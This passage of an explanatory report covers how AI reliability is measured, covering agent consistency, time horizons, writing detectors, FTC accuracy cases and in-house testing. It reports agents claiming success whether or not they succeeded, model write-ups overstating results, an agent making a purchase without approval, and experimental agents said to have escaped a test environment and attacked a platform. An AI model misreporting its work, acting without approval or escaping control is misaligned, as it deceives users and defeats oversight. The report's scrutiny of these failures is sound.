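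Neither version of the consistency score distinguishes repeated success from repeated failure. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that the model had an accuracy of 20.5% but a corrected outcome consistency of 0.76, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.66. Most of its consistency came from failing the same tasks repeatedly. A buyer should check accuracy alongside consistency, or ask how many tasks the agent completed correctly in all five runs.

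This also limits what the metrics could have revealed about the three incidents. Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency tests would have exposed the New York chatbot, because it gave different answers to the same question. But if the chatbot had given everyone the same illegal advice, it would have scored 1 for consistency. They also suggest that comparing repeated runs would have flagged Operator's purchase without approval, but that would work only if Operator usually asked for approval first. Their safety test would have been better suited to finding the problem, because it checks directly for missing approval.

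### Do agents fail at random?

Toloka, a company that supplies data to AI developers, argues in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* that inconsistency does not explain why agents fail. In its own tests of routine office tasks, retrying a failed task usually gave the same wrong answer, and models from rival companies tended to fail the same tasks in the same way. The best model completed 52% of the tasks reliably.

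If this is right, real agents resemble Agent B more than Agent A. But a business cannot plan around the failures until it has found them, and Toloka's agents reported success whether or not they succeeded. Toloka has a commercial interest in the view that agents need better training data. Its findings are compatible with Princeton's, because an agent can fail some tasks every time and others only occasionally.

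### How far the Princeton results reach

The τ-bench results come from 26 tasks set at one fictional airline, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. A difference of two or three points between models could easily be due to chance. The 19-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is much less likely to be.

The researchers also tested each benchmark with only one "scaffold", the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. A scaffold can affect a score as much as the model does. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with the Claude Code scaffold, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5*. It scored 42% and 33% with two other scaffolds, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Claude Code was also the cheapest of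 the three to run. The researchers also corrected some grading errors by hand, and have since declared CORE-Bench Hard solved on their leaderboard, Princeton University's *HAL*.

The reliability study ran GAIA with the scaffold that scored 33%, so its GAIA figures may understate how well the same models would do in a good commercial product. The researchers plan to test commercial scaffolds.

The researchers found and fixed other problems with the GAIA tests before the final version. The folder an agent worked in contained a file with the correct answer, and some agents looked up the answers on websites that hosted them. Both would have inflated the scores. Other faults lowered the scores, including a missing piece of software that made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

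The safety scores depend on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model used to assess whether an agent had broken a rule and how seriously. The reviewer on PREreview pointed out that nobody had fully established how reliable these assessments were, and also questioned the equal weights in the overall score. Variation in computing costs counts as much towards consistency as variation in results, though a bank would care far more about the results. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the weights are a matter of judgement and advise users to look at the metrics that matter to them.

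These limits make the size of the reliability gap uncertain, but they do not undermine the main finding that an agent's average success rate leaves out important information. The study also does not cover the best agents now available, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since May 2026.

### Longer tasks, but only half of them

AI agents can now do tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day of work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It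 found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation.

This is very fast progress, but someone who delegates a 27-hour task to such a model should expect it to fail about half the time. The horizon is much shorter at a higher success rate. Mordi's *Claude Opus 4.5 Hits 4-Hour 49-Minute Median on METR Tasks* reports that the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. At the same ratio, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete tasks of about two and a half hours 80% of the time. The ratio may well have changed, since both the models and the tasks are new.

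Mordi attributes the gap between the two horizons to inconsistency, but this does not follow. A model that completes half of all five-hour tasks might succeed on each one half the time, or it might always succeed on half of them and always fail the rest. Only repeated runs of the same tasks can distinguish these cases, as with Agents A and B.

### Work that looks finished

Many tasks have no answer that software can check, so users often rely on the agent's own account of what it achieved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human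 method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

A month later, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which suggests that agents may not reliably correct their own work.

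Work that misses that standard can still be useful. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against it, and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although it roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. A buyer who compared only the benchmark scores would have expected the two models to do about equally well. The tasks came from a single organisation, so the ranking might differ elsewhere.

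Models also differ widely in how often they guess when they do not know a fact. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. Its figures come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
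|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The "hallucination rate" reported by Artificial Analysis covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59%. It gives about 12 wrong answers and leaves 8 questions unanswered. Another model that answers 40 correctly and has a rate of 11% gives about 7 wrong answers but leaves 53 questions unanswered. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A wrong answer in a chat may do little harm, while an agent that guesses a customer's account number may then change the wrong account.

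### How reliable an unsupervised agent has to be

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks must succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time for its remaining failures not to matter. An agent that does 100 tasks a day would fail about once a day at 99%, once every ten days at 99.9% and once in almost three years at 99.999%. They do not think agents based on language models are on track to reach this range.

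That prediction may prove too pessimistic. The researchers acknowledge that extending their trend in a straight line would take agents to perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect progress to slow because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. METR's results show how quickly capability is growing, but they are based on a 50% success rate, so they don't show what happens above 99%.

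Rabanser and colleagues set a lower standard for agents whose work a person approves. They write that an inconsistent suggestion is "merely annoying, not dangerous" in this case, because it has to pass a human check. This is true only if the person checks properly, and the lawyer in the Farris case and the driver on Card Sound Road did not.

The person also has to see the work before it takes effect, and Operator never gave Fowler that chance.

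## Writing detectors, weapon scanners and the law on advertised accuracy

AI can write a passable essay in seconds, so teachers, editors and marketers often want to know whether a person wrote a text. Several companies sell software meant to detect AI writing. One, Workado of Arizona, advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate, and in 2025 the FTC brought a case over that claim.

### A score earned on research abstracts

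According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the model behind Workado's detector came from students in Norway, who developed it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. It was right 98.3% of the time on academic text.

Workado sold the detector for marketing copy and other everyday writing, at $49 a month for unlimited use. It said the software could recognise text from several AI models and was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. The company never tested it on such text, but the students had published results from their own tests. The model's best accuracy on non-academic writing was 74.5%, and it identified only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

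When the FTC announced the case, it called the 53% an accuracy rate, but the complaint shows that it is the sensitivity, the share of AI-written text that the detector caught. If that figure and the 74.5% overall accuracy came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI passages, the detector must have correctly identified about 96% of the human writing, because the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. The complaint's comparison with a coin toss would then hold only for AI-written text, since a coin would flag half of the human writing and the detector flagged only about 4%.

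The commission voted 3-0 to approve the final order against Workado. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order*. The company may not advertise how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) says the order lasts 20 years, with exceptions, and lists no payment among the order's provisions.

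### How good the current detectors are

The best detectors today rarely mistake human writing for AI. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on 495 passages that bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had written before 2022. It also had three AI models write a passage imitating each author and a second on the same topic from a short prompt.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plainly prompted AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
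|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Sixteen of the 19 texts that Originality.ai wrongly flagged were fiction. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to catch, and each detector missed at least about a quarter of them.

Other tests support this. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human and 200 AI texts. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used 1,992 human passages from six genres. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% in every genre, and GPTZero and Originality.ai less than 3%. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged 31% to 78%, depending on the genre. It was built on RoBERTa, the language model the Norwegian students had adapted. Jabarian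 and Imas set each detector's threshold to suit the test passages, which makes all the results look better, but Pangram also did well at fixed thresholds.

A detector can make no mistakes on the 495 passages in Epoch AI's test and still sometimes flag human writing as AI-generated. If errors are independent, a detector that wrongly flags 1 passage in 200 would have about an 8% chance of passing the test without a mistake. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* claims a false positive rate of 1 in 25,000 for academic essays. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would require testing about 75,000 human-written essays with no false flags.

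*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) reports a test of detectors on real applications to a US master's programme. Applicants in the first three years had almost no chance to use ChatGPT, so nearly all flags from that period must be wrong. GPTZero flagged 0.8% of those applicants and Pangram 0.3%. The error rate was no higher for international applicants. By contrast, Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* describes earlier results in which detectors falsely flagged more than half of essays by non-native English speakers. The low rates in the admissions study depend on a strict setting. The false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold when Isley and colleagues also counted less confident verdicts and essays that GPTZero classed as "mixed".

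In the 2025 applications, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the programme prohibited AI. With so many applicants using AI, almost every flag is correct. At a false positive rate of 0.8%, only about four of the 560 flagged in every 1,000 would be honest. If only 20 of 1,000 students used AI and the detector caught 18 of them, it would also flag about eight honest students, so almost a third of the accusations would be false. A university should therefore trust its detector's flags less as cheating declines.

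### What a correct flag proves

Even a correct flag shows only that AI shaped the wording. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Before the edits, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After the edits, GPTZero flagged 38% of these older abstracts and 49% of the newer ones, and Pangram flagged 64% of the older and 80% of the newer.

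The researchers then ran the AI-written versions through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, and fewer than 4% were still flagged. A student who uses AI to polish original work could therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the whole essay and then disguises it. The experiment probably overstates the risk for someone who only corrects grammar, because the researchers told the model to rewrite the text. Not all humanizers work as well, and Jabarian and Imas found that a different one, StealthGPT, did not help text evade Pangram.

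Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, received a zero for an essay on Christianity and Islam in autumn 2024. He has learning disabilities and had worked on the essay with a tutor from the university's support programme. Newsday reports that Turnitin, a detector many universities use, rated the essay 100% AI-generated, while two other detectors classified it as human-written. His professor thought the essay did not sound like him. The university sent Newby to a plagiarism workshop, and a second finding could have led to his expulsion.

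In January 2026 a judge ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record, calling its finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". By then his family had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs. The official who upheld the accusation had ignored the two favourable results and then decided Newby's appeal himself. Adelphi had defended Turnitin as reliable, but Turnitin says its detector should not be an educator's only tool.

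The ruling concerned the university's procedure, not Turnitin's accuracy. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student* (2026) explains that Newby brought a New York proceeding that tests whether an institution acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) counts one win for a student, two for schools and three pending cases, and says no court has held that a detector is itself unlawful.

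### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners to schools and stadiums. It said its Express scanner used AI to distinguish weapons from harmless objects such as laptops. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* lists other claims, including that the scanner would detect all weapons and cut staffing costs by 70%. According to Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Evolv also advertised screening up to 3,600 people an hour, nearly ten times as many as a metal detector. Government Technology reports that more than 800 schools in 40 states had installed the scanners.

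In November 2024 the FTC alleged that many of these claims were false or unsupported. In a passage quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, the FTC argued that calling the product "weapons detection" instead of a metal detector was "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal.

In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone brought into a school and used to stab a student. After school officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to 50%, according to the FTC. The agency's summary does not define this rate, but it probably means that half of the people who walked through set off a false alarm. Weapons are so rare that a scanner with only half of its alarms false would be remarkably good. At that rate, staff at a school with 1,000 students would have to check about 500 of them every morning.

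Evolv introduced another setting in 2023 to catch more knives, but told schools that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need extra staff. It also suggested using conveyor belts to take harmless items out of people's bags before the scan. The FTC argued that these additions made the system resemble the cheaper metal detectors it was meant to replace.

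The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about weapons detection, false alarms and how its scanners compare with metal detectors. Schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them. Evolv said the case was about its past marketing language, not the value of its scanners.

NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* reports high customer satisfaction and successful detections at schools, Disney sites and American football stadiums. NYU's Rachel Greenstadt called the gains real but saw "a big gap between the promises and the reality". A school's satisfaction is weak evidence of what share of weapons the scanners detect, because guards usually don't find out about the ones that get through.

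### When a claim needs evidence

US law requires a company that advertises a product's accuracy to have evidence for the claim before making it, though it does not require the product to be accurate. The FTC first determines what a reasonable customer would take an advertisement to mean, including what it implies. Workado's claim of "98.3% accuracy" implied that its detector would be that accurate on the kind of text its customers submitted.

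The agency then asks whether anyone could test the claim. Workado's advertisements also used the phrase "one of the most trusted in the industry", which is hard to test, and courts generally treat such vague praise as "puffery" that needs no proof. The single count in the complaint against Workado concerns the 98% figure. A claim can be testable without a percentage. The facial recognition company IntelliVision said its software had no gender or racial bias, and the FTC alleged in 2024 that it lacked the evidence for this too.

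A company must have a reasonable basis for a testable claim before first making it. Under the FTC's substantiation policy, which dates from the 1980s, the amount of evidence required depends on factors including the product, the harm a false claim could do and the cost of testing. An advertiser that says it has a certain level of proof must have at least that much.

The evidence also has to fit the claim. Workado had a real test result, but for the wrong kind of text. The FTC only has to show that a company lacked evidence for its claim, not that the claim was false, so a company that guessed 98% and turned out to be right would still have broken the rule.

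### Where enforcement stands

In December 2025 the FTC withdrew an order against another AI company, Rytr. It cited the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told the agency to review all its past orders and, where appropriate, change or withdraw those that unduly burden AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the plan.

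The FTC has set aside its order against Rytr, which sold a writing assistant that people could use to produce fake customer reviews. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025), the agency now holds that potential misuse is no basis for judging an AI tool. The case did not involve a claim about accuracy, so withdrawing the order leaves the substantiation rule intact. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the agency will demand evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair. Deception is a separate charge, and the final order against Workado came a month after the Action Plan. But the plan covers every order, including those against Workado and Evolv.

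State officials have their own powers, which Texas used against Pieces Technologies and California used against Tesla over its product names. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements. The other law allows public officials to act against a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or obstructs the community at large.

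The suit followed a July attack by experimental OpenAI agents, which escaped a test environment and targeted Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, those assurances were misleading, and OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

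These assurances describe how OpenAI tests its models, whereas Workado and Evolv made claims about how well their products work. A court can still compare the assurances with what OpenAI did. California's nuisance claim does not depend on them, so the state could lose on the misleading statements and still win an order to make the testing safer. The Florida Attorney General also sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that it had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe and played down its errors.

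### What a contract can take back

A contract can withdraw much of what an advertisement promised. In the United States, a business that buys software "as is" usually gives up the warranties the law would otherwise imply. Many contracts also state that they contain the whole agreement, which makes it hard to rely later on a figure a salesperson quoted. accessiBe's customers lost most of their claims because of terms like these.

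Such terms do not bind the FTC, and they have little effect on people like Newby, who had no contract with the company whose software checked his essay. A buyer who wants to rely on an accuracy figure should have it written into the contract, along with how accuracy is measured, the test conditions and what happens if the product falls short.

### Declared accuracy in the European Union

Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, vendors of "high-risk" systems must state in the instructions how accurate the systems are and which measures of accuracy they used. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, grade students or serve as safety components in medical devices. The article also requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lives.

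Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must cover performance for the specific groups on whom the system will be used. If these rules had applied to Workado, it would have had to give an accuracy figure for marketing text, because it sold the detector for use on such text.

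Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the vendor and the authorities and stop using it.

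The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 for the uses the act lists, such as hiring and education, and from August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The act sets no minimum accuracy level, and vendors are largely free to choose how they measure accuracy until technical standards settle the matter. It is also unclear how many of the products in this section would count as high-risk. The high-risk list includes software that detects prohibited behaviour during tests, which may not cover a detector for essays written at home. A weapon scanner at a school entrance does not obviously fit any category.

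The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts judge a defect by the safety people are entitled to expect and consider how the maker presented the product, so an exaggerated safety claim could count against the maker. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect once the claimant shows that one is likely.

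Makers cannot use a contract to exclude this liability. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage or loss of personal data files. In Europe, a student stabbed with a knife that a scanner missed might have a case, but a school that had wasted money on the scanner would not, nor would a student whose only loss was a grade.

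### Whether the law deters false claims

A settlement with one company may deter others from making false claims. Complaints are public, so any vendor can learn from the Workado complaint that a test on academic text does not support a claim about marketing copy. Breaking an FTC order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. Pangram and Turnitin still publish error rates precise enough for researchers to check, so not all vendors have retreated into vague language. But the size of the deterrent effect is unknown, because no one can count the false claims that companies decided not to make.

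Evidence that the law acts late is easier to find. Evolv settled two years after the stabbing. Workado stopped advertising the 98% figure in June 2024, ten months before the FTC announced its case. Companies also often face little or no penalty the first time, so a company might reasonably expect to earn more from advertising a false number than it would lose.

Vague claims are also legally safer, within limits. Workado could have kept "one of the most trusted" and probably avoided the case by dropping its percentage. Tesla's experience in California shows that even a product name can create legal trouble for a company if it misleads people about something specific. The EU's approach handles this problem better, because a vendor that must declare a figure cannot avoid scrutiny by leaving it out. However, it will apply to fewer products, and most of it has not yet taken effect.

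Neither approach does much to help people who are not customers. Workado had to email its eligible customers about the settlement, but not the writers whose work those customers had checked.

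## How organisations can find failures before they cause serious errors

Regulators usually act only after a false claim has misled buyers, so an organisation that wants to avoid the harm has to test the system itself. It can do this in nine steps, none of which requires access to the vendor's code:

1. Write down the vendor's claim as a statement that a test could refute.
2. Collect local cases with known answers and score the system on them.
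3. Run the system on live cases without acting on its output.
4. Set limits on what staff may use it for.
5. Start with a small group of users.
6. Keep checking a random sample of outputs.
7. Retest after every update.
8. Record near misses.
9. Decide before launch what would stop the system's use.

### Making the claim testable

Suppose a company buys software that reads suppliers' invoices and enters them in its accounts. The vendor advertises 98% accuracy, and a misread invoice costs the company $500 on average.

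Like Flock's figures for plates and characters, the 98% could refer to whole invoices or to single fields, so the company has to decide which it means before testing. A testable claim might be that version 4.2 enters the right supplier, amount and bank account on at least 98% of the invoices received since January. The company should write this claim down before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempting to decide that some errors don't count.

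The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a four-stage method for this kind of planning, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for building a test around an organisation's own objectives. NIST's separate statistical guidance from February 2026, also meant for buyers, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark from its "generalized accuracy", meaning its accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents. The invoice company needs the equivalent of generalised accuracy because it wants to know how well the system will handle next month's invoices.

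A written claim covers only the errors somebody thought of. If nobody mentioned duplicates, software that enters the same invoice twice could pass the test.

### How many cases a test needs

The company now picks invoices at random from its archive, and employees record the correct entries without seeing the software's output. Using an AI model for this would be cheaper but risky. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that AI models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

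Suppose the software misreads 20 of 200 invoices. Its accuracy in the sample is 90%, and the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is roughly 85% to 93%. The advertised 98% is so far outside this range that even this fairly small test is enough to refute the claim for this company's invoices.

Confirming that a system has a low error rate requires testing many cases. If invoice-reading software misread 2% of invoices, it would have about a 5% chance (0.98^150) of reading 150 random invoices correctly. A test of 150 random invoices with no errors therefore supports, at 95% confidence, an error rate below 2%. In general, no errors in n random cases supports a rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level.

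| Error rate to rule out | Random cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 2% | 150 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

The last row matches the severe hallucination rate that Pieces Technologies advertised. If the sample contains one error, the company checking invoices would need about 240 of them instead of 150 to rule out a 2% error rate. It should choose the sample size in advance, because a tester who keeps going until 150 in a row are correct will eventually get such a run even with software that misreads 2% of invoices.

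Random samples are poor at finding problems in small groups. Suppose 2% of a company's invoices are handwritten and its software misreads 15% of those. These errors add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate. A random sample of 1,000 invoices would include about 20 handwritten ones, with perhaps three errors. Three errors in 20 cases is consistent with a true error rate from about 5% to 36%.

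The company should therefore sample the handwritten invoices on purpose. If it tests 200 of them and finds 30 errors, the range narrows to between 11% and 21%. When it calculates the overall error rate, it must count the handwritten invoices at their real share of 2%, or the software will look worse than it is. This works only for groups the organisation can identify. A hospital can't deliberately sample patients with a particular accent, for example, if its records don't mention accents.

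### Running the system silently

In a silent trial, the system processes live cases but nobody acts on its output, so the organisation can evaluate the system before it affects anyone. Mass General Brigham did this with Epic's sepsis model for almost six months.

*The silent trial*, a paper from 2022, describes a model that researchers built to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. The model had an AUC of 0.90 in development but only 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial. The new patients differed from those in the original data in age and in which side the blocked kidney was on. The format of the images had also changed, which a test on archived images could easily have missed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent trial data.

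The length of a silent trial depends on how common true cases are. If 5% of hospital stays involve sepsis, a hospital has to run the model on about 2,000 stays to observe 100 cases.

Organisations need to do this work even when a regulator has approved the system. HealthDay (2026) reports a study of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. The researchers found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, and they could link only 2.5% of the devices to registered prospective trials, which follow new patients. Vendors may hold other evidence that the researchers did not find, so organisations have reason to ask for it.

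Silent trials can't show how people will respond to the system, since nobody sees its output. If the system works, the trial also delays its benefits. And there is no agreed way to run one, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI in use.

AI agents need a different kind of test because each action changes the agent's next input. A company can give the agent a copy of its database, run each task several times to check consistency, and compare the final records with the correct ones.

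### Setting limits and starting small

The invoice company could use its test results to keep handwritten invoices away from the software and to require a person's approval for payments above $10,000. It should build these limits into the system where it can, because a written rule depends on people following it. Tesla's manual excluded certain roads, for example, but drivers could still use Autosteer on them.

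Even a built-in limit covers only the tools the organisation knows about. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports views that NIST collected from about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One problem they raised was that employees with access to an approved AI tool may still use a personal account with an AI service for some queries.

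A pilot with a few users limits the damage from errors that earlier tests missed. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They checked 356 of the notes for omissions, hallucinations, bias and material that did not belong. They also rated how much harm each error could have done if nobody had corrected it.

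A pilot of this size is good at finding common errors but can miss rare ones. If the physicians had chosen the 356 notes at random and found no error of a particular kind, that kind could still have affected up to 0.8% of the 7,545 notes, or about 60. The first users may also be unusually keen or careful, so the organisation should keep measuring as it adds more people.

### Checking after launch

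An AI system's performance can drift after launch, so a company using one has to keep checking a random sample of its outputs, including those nobody has questioned. Suppose the company checks 50 invoices processed by the system each month and investigates if four or more are wrong. With a true error rate of 2%, this would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the error rate tripled to 6%, the company would have only a 35% chance of noticing in any given month, and would take almost three months on average. If it checked 200 invoices a month and investigated at nine or more errors, it would have about an 85% chance of noticing in the first month, with a similar rate of false alarms.

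Checking AI systems more often costs more, and nobody has settled how often is enough. Rao and colleagues list this as an open question and report that experts repeatedly asked for monitoring standards.

The company should also rerun its test cases whenever the software changes, though the software's name may not show that it has changed. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, notes that AI providers update several models without changing the name customers use to request them. The two commercial review tools he tested did not show a version, so he could identify what he had tested only by the date.

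The most useful way to compare an update with the old version is case by case. An update that corrects 12 errors and introduces 10 new ones barely changes the accuracy, but staff who have learned where the old version fails will now look for errors in the wrong places. The company should also add new invoices to the test set regularly, because a test on last year's invoices can't reveal problems with this year's.

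Random checks will miss most rare errors, so staff should also record near misses, which are errors caught before they cause harm. In the protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study of AI-written documents for patients leaving hospital, the treating physician records the errors in each document under seven preset categories. These categories include factual errors, omissions, hallucinations and contradictions. Fixed categories let an organisation see which kinds of error are becoming more common.

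It is hard to get people to report errors they have grown used to. *Rules Of The Road*, an article by the research and consulting firm Forrester, criticises the Roseville dispatch supervisor who had memorised a recurring false match instead of escalating it. Near-miss records also can't provide an error rate, because they include only the errors people noticed. A rise in reports may even be good news if it means staff are looking harder.

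Before launch, the company should also decide what would make it stop using the software. It might choose nine errors in a monthly sample of 200, any large payment to the wrong account, or an update it could not test. It has to give a named person authority to switch the software off, and keep enough staff who can process invoices by hand. Michigan Medicine could pause its sepsis alerts in 2020 because doctors and nurses could still diagnose sepsis without them.

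A threshold agreed in advance is harder to explain away once the organisation depends on the system. But there is little evidence about how well such thresholds work. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers calling for plans to retire medical AI models, but few direct studies of how organisations monitor, change or retire them.

### When human review pays

Checking every output by hand is worthwhile when the average review saves more than it costs. The average saving is the error rate multiplied by the average loss from an error and the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the invoice software really does misread only 2% of invoices, each error loses the company $500 on average, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. Each review then saves an average of 0.02 × $500 × 0.6 = $6. A five-minute check by an employee who costs $48 an hour costs $4, so checking every invoice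 is worthwhile. If an update halved the error rate, each review would save only $3, and the company could go back to checking a sample.

The average can mislead when errors are concentrated in a few cases. Handwritten invoices have an error rate of 15%, and each review of one saves $45. The company should keep reviewing those even after it stops reviewing the rest.

The rule also leads an organisation to review too little if it counts only its own losses, as when a hospital leaves out harm to patients or a police force leaves out harm to drivers. Reviewers can also introduce errors by changing correct outputs, and the organisation should subtract the resulting losses from the losses that review prevents.

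Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out a similar rule using minutes of time. In his example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to correct it, while an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of the AI's drafts contain an error. But to show at 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%, someone must check 352 drafts and find them all correct. An organisation therefore has to check many drafts before it can justify stopping.

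Trusting an AI system too much does more harm than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, the AI makes errors often enough that even someone who thinks it is ten times better than it is still does some checking. That person saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses about 33 minutes overall, once the effects of missed errors are included. Someone who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is loses only about 7 minutes.

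Lijo also tested this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When he told it that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. The experiment involved one AI model and is not direct evidence about human reviewers, though they also have to decide how much to check based on what they believe about the system.

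### Planting errors to test the reviewers

The 60% in the invoice calculation would usually be a guess, and reviewers' performance varies widely. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of almost 90%. The lawyer in the Farris case, by contrast, missed three invented quotations.

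A company can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding invoices with known errors to their queue. It has to keep a list of these invoices so that it can remove any the reviewers miss before paying them out. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate is 60%, but the true share could be from about 46% to 72%. Across that range, each review would be worth between $4.60 and $7.20.

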